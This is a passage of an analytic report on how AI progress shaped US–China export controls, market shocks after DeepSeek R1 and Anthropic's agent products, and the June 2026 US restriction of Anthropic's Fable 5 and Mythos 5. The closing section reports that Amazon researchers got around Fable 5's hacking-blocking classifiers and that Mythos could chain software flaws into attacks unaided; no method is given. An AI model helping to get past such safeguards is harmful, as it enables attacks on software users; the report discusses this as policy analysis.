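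AI had more influence on the American decision to require licences for the H20, the best AI chip that Nvidia could then sell to China. DeepSeek released R1, a strong reasoning model, in January 2025. At a Senate hearing that month, Howard Lutnick, soon to be commerce secretary, blamed Nvidia's chips for DeepSeek's success and promised to stop such sales. The licence requirement came 11 weeks after R1, but also in the worst week of the tariff dispute. The administration let sales resume in July, after trade relations had improved.

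On 29 September BIS extended its restrictions to any company at least 50% owned by blacklisted companies (Cleary Gottlieb, *BIS significantly expands application of export control restricted party lists*, 2025). This stopped blacklisted companies from buying through subsidiaries. China replied ten days later with its broadest controls so far. Trivium China (2025) reported that foreign companies would need a Chinese licence to ship products containing more than 0.1% Chinese rare earths, an approach modelled on American chip rules. A ministry spokesman said the measures responded to both the September rule and the risk of diversion (Mayer Brown, *PRC Announces New Export Controls on Rare Earth and Battery Materials*, 2025).

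Under its rare earth export rules, China would review case by case any export meant for making advanced chips or for AI with potential military uses (Jones Day, *China imposes extraterritorial export control measures over rare earth items*, 2025). But the rules responded to a change in ownership law, and no new AI model visibly affected their timing.

### Why both sides accepted a truce

Trump threatened an extra 100% tariff on Chinese goods the day after China's October announcement. Three weeks later he and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, and agreed to ease some restrictions. The United States suspended its subsidiary rule for a year from 10 November, and China paused its October controls for the same period. China kept its April licensing requirements for seven rare earths, and the United States kept its main restrictions on AI chips.

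The United States and China could badly hurt each other, because China depends on foreign chips and chipmaking equipment and American industry depends on Chinese rare earths. If China's controls returned, they could halt production of goods from smartphones to F-35 fighter jets, according to The Conversation's *Trump races to stop November 10 time bomb* (2026).

The truce also avoids the commitment problem that makes preventive war likely, because export controls are easy to bring back. If Washington breaks the truce, Beijing can restore its rare-earth rules within days, and Washington can restore its chip controls as quickly if Beijing breaks it. This works only while each country depends on the other's exports. The United States and its allies are paying for new rare-earth mines and magnet factories while China builds up its own chip industry, and whichever country ends its dependence first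 will have less reason to keep the truce.

In September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that the truce would run for only two more months, to 10 January 2027, while the governments explored a bigger deal (ChinaTechNews, *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10*, 2026). China confirmed its part on 9 November (AsiaOne, *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*, 2026). Trump and Xi did not change any tariffs when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November (China Briefing, *Shenzhen APEC 2026*, 2026), and the dispute over AI chips remained unresolved.

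### China's draft controls on AI

For most of 2026 neither side added a major control, and the United States loosened one. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for some chip exports to China. It capped shipments of each chip to China at half the volume sold for use in the United States. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had lobbied for looser limits, and Trump had approved sales of the H200, a much stronger chip than the H20.

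China then moved to control exports of AI itself. Manus, a start-up with roots in China, drew worldwide attention in early 2025 with an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks for a user. It moved its headquarters to Singapore that summer, and in December Meta announced it would buy the company for $2 billion to $2.5 billion. Chinese authorities opened an investigation within two weeks and prohibited the sale in April 2026. Rong (2026), in the Chinese magazine *South Reviews*, describes the affair as an important influence on the export controls that followed.

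On 16 October 2026 Announcement No. 48 of China's commerce and science ministries (2026) proposed to ban or restrict exports of 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. The public had until 15 November to comment, but exporters had to register transfers of the listed technologies at once. Rong reports that a large model's core technology would need a licence if the model meets any one of these conditions:

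- training used at least 10^26 operations, the same threshold that the AI Diffusion Rule set for model weights
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up its weights
- it ranks among the world's ten most capable models

AI progress will widen the scope of the first two conditions without any new decision, because developers train larger models every year. But the draft exempts technology that is already public, including the open versions of Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max. It also leaves foreign customers free to use Chinese models over the internet, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

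The commerce ministry called the revision routine and denied that it targeted any country. But in answers to reporters published by CCTV News (2026), a ministry spokesperson also justified it by citing unprecedented activity in AI innovation and AI that writes malicious code, which criminals could use to attack critical infrastructure. *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports* (Chan, 2026) quotes an analyst who saw the revision as a response to Western restrictions on technology. *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology* (China Money Network, 2026) reports that the trade expert Wendy Cutler warned that the United States might retaliate.

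The ministry's description has some support. China has revised this list several times since 2001, and in 2020 it added recommendation algorithms while the American government was pressing for a sale of TikTok. The Manus case is similar, since China again acted when a foreign buyer wanted a successful Chinese product. AI progress made Manus worth buying, so the draft is the control in this sequence that AI progress most clearly helped cause. The October list also includes solar and biomedical technologies, whose inclusion AI does not explain.

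Within days the United States sanctioned five Chinese companies linked to Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer whom a jury had convicted of stealing AI secrets. A judge had since dismissed the economic espionage charges and sentenced him to 12 months, according to the Associated Press's *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms* (2026). The United States also told its civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI, which China's commerce ministry condemned, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026). No public evidence shows that either step was a response to the draft.

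### Megaspeed and remote access

Chinese companies can use American chips without importing them by renting computing time in data centres abroad. Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that began as the overseas arm of a Chinese video game developer, grew quickly by renting out such chips. *Jensen is out but Nvidia chips still hard to control* (Chng, 2026) reports that Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary bought at least $4.8 billion of Nvidia-based equipment in under two years. Much of it came through the American arm of Inspur, a Chinese company on the US blacklist. Megaspeed rented computing power to Chinese customers, including Alibaba, and nothing on the public record showed that it had broken the law.

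Singapore began investigating Megaspeed in February 2025 and questioned Alice Huang, then the company's chief executive, but did not find enough evidence of a crime. In October 2026 The New York Times reported that American intelligence agencies believed she had passed information to Beijing and had a close relationship with Jensen Huang, who is not related to her. Trump announced an FBI investigation, and Jensen Huang resigned from Nvidia on 12 November. ABC News' *Megaspeed says Alice Huang left in 2025* (2026) reports that the Justice Department has not concluded that Alice Huang was a spy, and that China denies she was. Megaspeed denies breaking export rules and has hired lawyers to investigate.

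Three days after the resignation, BIS released a rule on remote access. From 19 November companies need a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre they know will provide a significant amount of computing power to Chinese companies. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, BIS's measure of a chip's speed, or roughly 760 of Nvidia's H200 chips. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above that level have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with exceptions for some American-owned buyers.

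BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to stop companies from using remote computing to get around existing restrictions. The Megaspeed scandal probably did not cause the rule. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) calls it "long-awaited", and the House of Representatives had passed a bill on remote access in January. In May BIS had also confirmed that overseas subsidiaries of Chinese companies need licences for advanced chips (Crowell & Moring, *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D:5 and Macau-headquartered entities*, 2026). The scandal may still have affected the timing. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, and an expert quoted in Stan's *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026) had never seen a BIS rule written outside the agency.

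Congress may go further. In early December it was considering stricter chip controls as part of its annual defence bill.

### AI progress or a trade war

Fifteen of the moves in the table tightened controls. AI progress, or the expectation of it, was the most likely trigger for no more than four of them. Of the others, four followed the other side's latest control, four closed workarounds, two were responses to tariffs, and the reason for the antimony licences is unclear.

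The frequency of new controls also fits a trade war better than it fits AI progress. The table lists six tightening moves in 2025, the year of the tariffs, and only two in 2026, when AI was advancing faster but the truce was in force. If the speed of AI progress had been the main influence, 2026 should have had more. The numbers are small, and counting different moves would change them.

Both countries also used similar measures before AI mattered much. China restricted rare-earth exports during a dispute with Japan in 2010. The United States imposed broad tariffs on China in 2018 and blacklisted the technology company Huawei in 2019.

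AI progress explains what governments restrict better than when they do it. If AI were not improving, Washington would have had little reason to limit one kind of data-centre chip, and Chinese companies would not have rented billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia equipment abroad. Closing workarounds is therefore also partly a response to AI, because better AI makes chips more valuable and gives buyers more reason to evade the rules. If the four moves to close workarounds count, AI had a part in eight of the fifteen.

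China also responded faster than one would expect from the record on nuclear programmes. Three times it responded to an American rule within ten days, probably because officials had prepared measures in advance. A government that has already prepared an export control could impose it even in the last three months of an 18-month takeoff.

### Effects on Chinese AI

The chip controls have reduced the computing power available to Chinese companies. Jensen Huang said in October 2025 that Nvidia's share of China's market for advanced AI chips had fallen from 95% to zero. Chinese chipmakers could not fill the gap quickly. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 advanced AI chips that year, while analysts estimated that Nvidia sold about a million H20 chips in China in 2024. In an Epoch AI dataset of large AI supercomputers, the United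 States had about 75% of the computing power in March 2025 and China about 15%. The dataset covers only a fraction of the world's total and probably misses some Chinese sites.

By Gan's formula, a lab with a fifth of its rival's research compute would advance at about 45% of its rival's pace. Chinese models have not fallen behind that quickly. Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that they had trailed the best American models by an average of seven months since 2023. Rented chips, published research, copying and more efficient methods probably all helped.

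DeepSeek's V3, the base model for R1, is the best-documented example of efficiency under scarcity. DeepSeek trained it on 2,048 H800s, which Nvidia had slowed down to satisfy the 2022 rules. The H800 calculates as fast as the unrestricted version but exchanges data with other chips more slowly. DeepSeek's engineers set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip to manage that traffic. They also designed the model so that only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters are active at a time. The final training run took about 2.8 million chip-hours, which DeepSeek valued at $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments. The engineers reduced their use of what the controls had made scarce, which suggests that the controls shaped their work.

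Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who supports the controls, argued that V3 was roughly on the existing trend of falling costs and that American labs could use the same methods with more chips. If so, the chip shortage led Chinese labs to spend less but didn't give them a lasting advantage. Chinese companies would now find it hard to rent a cluster like V3's, which had about 2.7 times the computing power that the new rule allows a data centre to supply to them without a licence.

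Release dates give a less direct measure. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had delayed its next model after failing to train it on Huawei's chips. In November 2026 The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to Nvidia chips overseas. In Gan's model a lab works at half speed if it loses three quarters of its research compute, so Moonshot's estimate implies that it depends heavily on those chips. The estimate is the company's own forecast, though, and a company that wants the rule relaxed has reason to exaggerate.

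There is no sign that China's mineral restrictions slowed American AI. The shortages of 2025 mainly hurt manufacturers such as carmakers, and the truce ended the broadest controls before they could affect chip production much.

### Slower progress or faster self-reliance

Jensen Huang called the chip controls a failure in May 2025, arguing that they had cost Nvidia its Chinese customers and pushed China to develop its own chips. Nvidia had an obvious interest in that argument, but China's behaviour gives it some support. When Washington allowed H20 sales again later that year, Chinese regulators discouraged companies from buying the chips, which suggests that the government wanted more than just the best chips available.

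Supporters of the controls can answer that China was pursuing self-reliance anyway. It set up a national fund for its chip industry in 2014, eight years before the first American rules. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the bans on advanced chips and had never been money. Huawei's low output also suggests that subsidies and protected demand cannot quickly replace foreign equipment and memory.

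The two sides are partly talking about different periods. Export controls reduce China's chip supply at once, but its domestic industry needs years to replace the lost chips. If AI takes decades to transform the world, China may end up with a stronger chip industry than it would have built without the controls. If the takeoff begins in 2027 and lasts 18 months, as some of the AI Futures Project's forecasts imply, most of that benefit would come too late, and the controls would mainly slow China.

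Slowing China's AI progress would not necessarily make the takeoff safer. The controls widen the American lead, and a state that expects to fall far behind has more reason to sabotage its rival. Once the controls have cut China off from American chips, Washington also loses the threat of withholding them, one of the two threats that made the truce possible.

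## The DeepSeek crash of January 2025 and the software share slump of early 2026

In January 2025, DeepSeek's R1 model wiped about $590 billion off Nvidia's market value in a single day, because investors feared that AI would need far fewer chips than they had assumed. R1 later contributed to an American export control. In early 2026, software companies' shares slid after new AI products made investors fear that AI would do the work those companies charge for.

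### DeepSeek and Nvidia

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) shows that R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on mathematical and scientific reasoning at a small fraction of the price. A million tokens of output (a token is a short piece of text) cost $2.19 from R1 and $60 from o1-preview. DeepSeek reported spending $5.6 million on its final training run, compared with outside estimates of around $79 million for GPT-4, though later analyses raised doubts about DeepSeek's claims.

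American share prices reacted a week after the release. On Monday 27 January Nvidia fell 17%, breaking the record for a one-day loss of market value, which was the $279 billion it had lost the previous September, according to The Edge Singapore. Chip, power and infrastructure companies with a stake in AI lost more than $1 trillion between them (Nukta (2025)). The S&P 500 index of large American companies fell only 1.5%, and Meta and Alibaba, which use chips rather than sell them, both rose. Companies were also reporting earnings at the time, so Taboga does not attribute these moves to R1 alone. Still, general economic news would be unlikely to hit chipmakers so hard and spare their customers.

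Investors learned almost nothing new that weekend. DeepSeek had published its training cost a month earlier, and OpenAI had shown comparable reasoning ability the previous autumn. But more people were paying attention. Analyses of R1 had circulated, and DeepSeek's free app had overtaken ChatGPT at the top of Apple's American download chart. In the hazard equation, visibility jumped while the capability of the best AI did not change.

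Nvidia's shares rose 8.9% the next day. On 18 February they traded above $143, higher than just before the crash, and The Japan Times (2025) linked the last part of the recovery to the launch of xAI's Grok 3. They did not close at a new record until June (Leswing, *Nvidia shares hit record as AI chipmaker again becomes world’s most valuable*), but by then the tariff dispute had also shaken the market.

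The companies that buy most of the chips raised their budgets. Within two weeks of the crash, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft had announced plans to spend a combined $325 billion in 2025, according to TechCentral's *DeepSeek fails to deter $325-billion gamble of the century* (2025). Their spending had already risen 63% in 2024, and executives promised to accelerate it (The Irish Times' *Big Tech lines up over $300bn in AI spending for 2025* (2025)).

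The fear behind the crash also proved wrong, at least for the next 18 months. Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose from $44 billion in early 2025 to $82 billion a year later. On OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many AI models, weekly use grew from 0.53 trillion tokens in the week of R1's release to 58 trillion in July 2026. Taboga calls this an example of the Jevons paradox, in which people use more of a resource when they can use it more efficiently. OpenRouter handles a small and unusual part of the world's AI use, but Nvidia's revenue supports the same conclusion.

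The crash may have mattered more in Washington than on Wall Street. Howard Lutnick's Senate hearing took place two days later, and without the crash, DeepSeek might have attracted much less interest there.

### Claude Cowork and software shares

On 12 January 2026 Anthropic introduced Claude Cowork, an AI agent for office work. On 30 January it added 11 free plug-ins, each for a different white-collar function. One handled legal work, and on 3 February shares in Thomson Reuters, which sells legal research tools, fell about 16%. Struta (2026), writing for S&P Global, also blamed the slump in software shares on new coding tools from Anthropic and OpenAI, which could help customers build software they would otherwise rent. Traders called the slump the "SaaSpocalypse", after software as a service, the industry's term for selling software by subscription.

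Estimates of its size differ mainly because they start on different dates:

| Measure | Period | Fall |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 software and services index | 28 January to about 10 February | about 8%, or $1 trillion |
| A software index that includes Oracle, Salesforce and Workday | 12 January to 23 February | 25% |
| A large fund that holds software shares | September 2025 to early February | 32% |

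The first figure comes from Cyber Daily's *Anthropic's latest products cause stock market slump as traditional SaaS offerings questioned* (2026) and the last from Dubach's *The SaaSpocalypse Paradox*. The last period begins almost four months before Cowork existed, so Anthropic's products can't explain the whole slump. But they probably explain why it sped up in late January and why legal publishers' shares fell just after a legal plug-in appeared.

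The alarm grew after Citrini Research, a small investment research firm, published a fictional memo on 22 February, written as if in June 2028. In it, AI agents have replaced so many office workers that consumer spending has collapsed, unemployment has passed 10% and the S&P 500 has fallen 38% from its peak. The scenario spread widely over the weekend, and on Monday the shares of several companies it named fell sharply. IBM lost 13% the same day, after Anthropic described how Claude could modernise programs in COBOL, an old language that many banks still run on IBM machines. President Trump had also just announced a new global tariff, so it is unclear how much of Monday's fall the scenario caused.

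If the scenario did move prices, the link between AI progress and market shocks is weaker than it looked. The memo gave investors a vivid account of where existing AI might lead, and some of them sold, but it revealed nothing about what AI could do. Shocks like this depend on how people interpret progress as well as on progress itself, so their timing is very hard to predict.

Software shares began to recover around that time, as Anthropic announced partnerships with software companies. The partnerships suggested that AI labs might sell through established firms as well as compete with them.

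### Why good and bad news can both lower prices

A share is worth the profits that investors expect from it, discounted because future money is worth less than money today. In the simplest model, a company's payouts grow at a constant rate g for ever and investors require a return r, so the price is

P = D / (r − g)

where D is next year's payout. Suppose that r is 10%. If investors expect growth of 8%, they will pay 50 times next year's payout. If they then lower their forecast to 7%, they will pay only 33 times, and the price falls by a third. For a company expected to grow at 3%, the same one-point cut takes the price from 14.3 to 12.5 times the payout, a fall of 12.5%. Expensive shares therefore fall further on the same news. The model exaggerates, because no company grows at 8% for ever, but the pattern holds for shorter periods of fast growth.

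High valuations for chipmakers and software firms also depended on AI progress staying within a fairly narrow range. Chipmakers needed AI to be useful and to keep requiring enormous amounts of hardware, so news that it was cheaper than expected threatened their valuations. Software firms needed it to be useful enough to sell as an extra feature but not good enough to replace their products, so their valuations were vulnerable to news that it was more capable than expected.

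Dubach points out that in early 2026 investors were also selling shares in companies that build data centres, because they feared AI would not earn enough to cover the cost. He thinks this contradicts their fears about software, since AI can't both fail commercially and destroy the software industry, but the two fears are compatible if competition keeps AI cheap. AI could then take customers from software firms while its developers earned little and most of the gains went to users. R1 was early evidence that this could happen. Investors may also be unsure which outcome to expect, and greater uncertainty about the two can lower both groups of shares even if only one happens.

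Moonshot's Kimi K3, released on 16 July 2026, shows how the losses depend on which assumption fails. In Taboga's comparison the S&P 500 fell 1.5% on each occasion, and the Nasdaq 100 index fell 3.0% after R1 and 3.1% after K3. But the companies that lost most were different:

| Share price change | After DeepSeek R1 | After Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Index of chipmakers | −9.1% | −5.8% |
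| MiniMax | not yet listed | −17.1% |
| Zhipu | not yet listed | −35.1% |

K3 was not especially cheap, so it gave investors little reason to expect lower demand for chips. It was a strong new competitor for Zhipu and MiniMax, which sell little besides AI models. Alibaba and Tencent also develop models but have large other businesses, and their shares fell by less than 1.5%.

Investors reacted to K3 at once but took a week to react to R1. The lag may be getting shorter because they have learned to watch Chinese releases more closely. This is only one comparison, though, and the 2026 figures also reflect renewed fighting between the United States and Iran and a wider fall in chip shares.

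### Market reactions to ordinary releases

Crashes are memorable, so they are a poor guide to how investors usually respond. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026, revised from a 2025 paper) examines 30 dates from November 2022 to December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. It tracks the yields on US government bonds from 30 trading days before each release to 30 days after. A bond's yield is the annual return a buyer gets by holding it until it is repaid, and it falls when the bond's price rises. The payments on these bonds don't depend on any one company's profits, so changes in their yields are better evidence than share prices of what investors expect for the whole economy.

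Yields fell around the releases, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. Andrews and Farboodi tested whether this could be chance by repeating the calculation 5,000 times with random dates from the same years. With a window of 15 trading days, the random dates produced a change as extreme about 4% of the time, after a correction for testing many bonds at once. With a 30-day window they did so 13% of the time, which is not significant by the usual standard.

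They also sorted the releases by how forecasts moved on Metaculus, a website where users predict when general AI will arrive. Yields fell significantly around the 17 releases where the typical forecast moved earlier, and did not change significantly around the other 13, where it moved later.

The fall in yields is puzzling, because people who expect AI to make them much richer, or to kill them, have less reason to save, which should push yields up. Taken literally, the results imply that the average release cut expected consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year, or cut the annual chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or unlimited abundance, by about 0.1 percentage points. Andrews and Farboodi accept that there could be other explanations, such as the gains from AI going mainly to wealthy people who save a lot.

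Kung and Paron's *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* suggests another. Faster growth raises tax revenue much more than government spending, which makes government debt safer and more valuable. They calculate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of productivity growth a year would add $1.3 trillion to the value of American debt, and would lower yields by about 0.7 percentage points if investors fully allowed for it. The observed falls in yields would then mean that investors expect AI to help a little. But the argument relies on Congress not spending the extra revenue on tax cuts, which it did after the surpluses of the late 1990s.

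*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) weakens the original finding. Björkegren added releases of open-weight models, which anyone can download, bringing the total to 47. Yields fell by about 0.1 points around releases of closed models, rose by about 0.1 around open ones and hardly changed overall. He also found no meaningful difference according to whether Metaculus forecasts moved earlier or later. If AI capability alone drove yields, open and closed models should not have had opposite effects.

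Results for shares are mixed too. Andrews and Farboodi found no clear pattern in the S&P 500 or Nvidia. But *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) found that the shares most sensitive to AI beat the least sensitive by about 1.1 percentage points over the three days around 29 releases by leading labs. For 36 releases by other developers, the gap was only about 0.3 points. A market-wide index can hide such a gap because gains for some companies offset losses for others.

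*AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) examines the software slump by comparing eight companies that supply or maintain older computer systems, 16 financial firms that depend on such systems and seven software or infrastructure firms. The sample is small, but the suppliers' shares fell most around AI news on 24 February, since faster modernisation would threaten their revenue directly. This suggests that investors were distinguishing between business models rather than selling anything connected to software.

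Most releases move prices modestly, and a few cause panics. Of the 47 releases in Björkegren's sample, which includes DeepSeek's models, only R1 clearly set off a crash. That suggests about a 2% chance per release, but with only one case the true figure could be anywhere from almost zero to about 11%. If the chance per release is fixed (a step hazard), the monthly risk rises as labs release models more often. The four labs that Andrews and Farboodi studied had six release dates in 2023 and 16 in 2025. At that rate of about 2% per release, the annual chance of a crash would have risen from about 12% to 29%.

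### Debt and the warnings of 2026

A fall in share prices can force a company to act if it has borrowed heavily, but not if it has little debt. Suppose a firm owns data centres worth $100 million and owes $70 million. If their value falls by 20%, the owners' stake shrinks from $30 million to $10 million. If it falls by 30%, the owners have nothing left, and lenders may refuse to renew the loans. The firm must then sell assets or cancel projects, which lowers the value of similar assets held by other indebted firms.

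AI companies and their suppliers now borrow much more than they did when DeepSeek released R1. The Bank of England estimated in November 2026 that AI-related bond sales by the largest technology firms would more than double during the year to over $305 billion, about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings (Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026)). Investment has risen about as fast, so these firms may not depend on debt much more than before, but lenders could now lose far more.

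The five largest American technology firms invested $380 billion in 2025, and forecasts for 2026 are about twice that. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, calculate that the firms risk bankruptcy unless their expected profits grow to match this spending. Their investment is therefore a bet on very fast growth, and a much larger one than in early 2025.

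The International Monetary Fund (IMF) also warned, in October 2026, of market turmoil if investment, borrowing and profit expectations outrun real productivity gains, according to IANS's *IMF warns AI boom could spark market turmoil* (2026). Its April *Global Financial Stability Report* (2026) had explained how debt and close ties between institutions could amplify a shock that began elsewhere. The European Central Bank's November *Financial Stability Review* (2026) pointed to circular financing, in which, for example, a chipmaker invests in an AI company that spends the money on its chips. Such deals make it hard to tell how much real demand there is.

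On 9 November, Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, named three possible triggers: investors may have overvalued the returns, profits may arrive late, or public trust in AI may weaken (EconoTimes' *BoE's Bailey says AI investment poses risks to financial stability* (2026)). The first two are disappointments, and none is a frightening advance in AI. The software slump, by contrast, began because AI looked too capable.

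These warnings describe a vulnerability but don't predict when prices will fall. Officials often warn about high prices for years before a fall, and sometimes no fall comes. In this case, a larger drop did follow in November 2026.

### Effect on investment

A fall in share prices slows an AI takeoff only if it reduces investment in chips, data centres or research. Neither of these two episodes did so visibly. The combined plans of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft rose after each one:

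| When announced | Planned spending | Recent event |
|---|---|---|
| Early February 2025 | about $325 billion for 2025 | DeepSeek crash |
| Early February 2026 | about $630 billion for 2026 | Software slump |
| July 2026 | $720–745 billion for 2026 | Kimi K3 |
| October 2026 | $720–740 billion for 2026 | None of similar size |

The February 2026 figure comes from *Big Tech's $630 billion AI spree now rivals Sweden's economy, unsettling investors* (Angelo, 2026), and the later ones come from *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). Microsoft made the small cut in October and blamed it on late deliveries of capacity from other companies. Actual spending in the third quarter was over $210 billion, 84% more than a year earlier. Plans might have risen even faster without the crashes, but any lost spending is hard to see when the increases are this large.

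The four firms could ignore the falls because they earn large profits from advertising, cloud computing and software, so they don't have to sell shares to pay for data centres. Labs that spend more than they earn, and data centre operators that rely on loans, are more exposed to such falls. The software slump also did more harm to the companies AI was displacing than to those building it, so it gave investors little reason to withdraw money from AI.

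The release of R1, which set off the DeepSeek crash, probably sped up AI progress slightly. DeepSeek published its methods along with the model's weights, so other labs could use both, and American companies later released more open models of their own.

The effect of a crash severe enough to stop investment would depend heavily on when it came. In Gan's model, a lab whose compute permanently stopped growing on the first day of an 18-month takeoff would need about 32 months to finish. If growth stopped in month 12 instead, the lab would finish only about five weeks late, because it would already have most of the chips it needed and AI would be doing much of the research. In practice, data centres take a year or more to build, so a crash during a short takeoff would mostly cancel capacity that would have arrived after the takeoff ended. A crash before the takeoff began would cause the greatest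 delay and could also postpone its start.

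## The withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the US government restricted access to Anthropic's two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, because of what they could do. Anthropic switched both off for every customer and did not fully restore them until 1 July. Market panics, by contrast, leave AI models in use. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes the restriction as the first time the US government had explicitly limited the release of a leading AI model.

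### From Mythos to the executive order

Anthropic announced the first Mythos model on 7 April. It could find unknown flaws in software, even in code that experts had examined for decades, and combine several into a complete attack without human help. Anthropic considered it too dangerous for general release. Through Project Glasswing, it gave access to 12 American technology and financial firms, and then to about 40 more companies, so that they could repair their systems before attackers had similar tools.

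The government first responded with an executive order. The White House postponed a signing planned for 21 May over concerns that the order would hurt American competitiveness, and cut the proposed review period from 90 days to 30, according to *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, by the law firm Taft. Trump signed it on 2 June. Under the order (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026), the National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests to decide which models are skilled enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". Officials had 60 days to design a voluntary framework through which developers could give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners received them. The order explicitly does not authorise compulsory licensing.

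### From release to withdrawal

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to Glasswing partners. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the two share one underlying model, but Fable has much stronger safeguards, including classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests for help with hacking. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, soon found a way around these safeguards. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about it, and stressed that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every company's leading models. At least five other companies called senior officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

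At 1 p.m. the next day, officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down. At 5:21 p.m., a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required a licence before any foreign national could use the models, even one who worked for Anthropic in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it had cut off access for everyone by about 10 p.m.

Lutnick's stated reason was that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Reports conflict on whether the government had asked Amazon to test Fable. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) also relays a claim that officials suspected a China-linked group had already used the bypass. According to Struta,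 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in July that the government based the decision on its own risk assessment, not on a phone call.

The Amazon report seems to have revealed little new capability. Anthropic found that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could identify the same software flaws, and that every model it tested could reproduce the one working attack. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but Katie Moussouris, a security expert Anthropic showed the report to, also thought the government's response was disproportionate. Officials had known since April what Mythos could do, but on 11 June they lost confidence in the safeguards that separated it from the public.

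The lag therefore depends on which event counts as the trigger:

| Event | Date | Days until the withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic announces Mythos | 7 April | 66 |
| Trump signs the executive order | 2 June | 10 |
| Anthropic releases Fable 5 | 9 June | 3 |
| Jassy calls Bessent | 11 June | 1 |

Even the longest of these lags is much shorter than the years that governments took to attack nuclear programmes. The government could move quickly because it only had to send a letter to one company on its own territory.

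### The legal basis

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a particular company needs an export licence. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two sources of authority. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations allows BIS to require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia.

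Both were a stretch. The Commerce Department had never treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as a controlled technology. It had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software was not an export, and Congress was considering a bill that would give the department power over remote access. The department had also never used the military intelligence provision to require licences for foreigners of every nationality. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

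In a letter published by the office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), four members of Congress from both parties asked whether the department had tested rival models against the same standard. Kessler later confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the letter to Anthropic, and argued that no such review was needed. Legal doubts like these do little to prevent a shock, because lawsuits usually take much longer than the 18 days the controls lasted.

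### Restoration and cost

On 26 June Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign employees and a group of trusted partners from the controls on Mythos 5. He lifted the remaining controls four days later. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also wrongly blocks ordinary coding requests more often. The company promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards, prompt reports of serious bypasses, and computing power for official testing.

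Anthropic did not publish an estimate of lost revenue. Its older models stayed online, which must have limited the damage, but the withdrawal came just after it had raised money at a valuation of $965 billion and while it was preparing to go public. Herrera and Nolan called the controls an existential threat to the company, a claim that would have been more plausible if the controls had lasted for months.

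The effect on research was probably small. Anthropic's foreign staff lost their best tools for two weeks, but the order did not stop their American colleagues from using the models or the company from training new ones. Gan's model gives an upper limit on the delay. A lab that stopped all capability research for 18 days at the start of an 18-month takeoff would finish about six days late, because its compute would keep growing in the meantime. The same stoppage in the last month would delay it by about 17 days.

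### Whether the government singled out Anthropic

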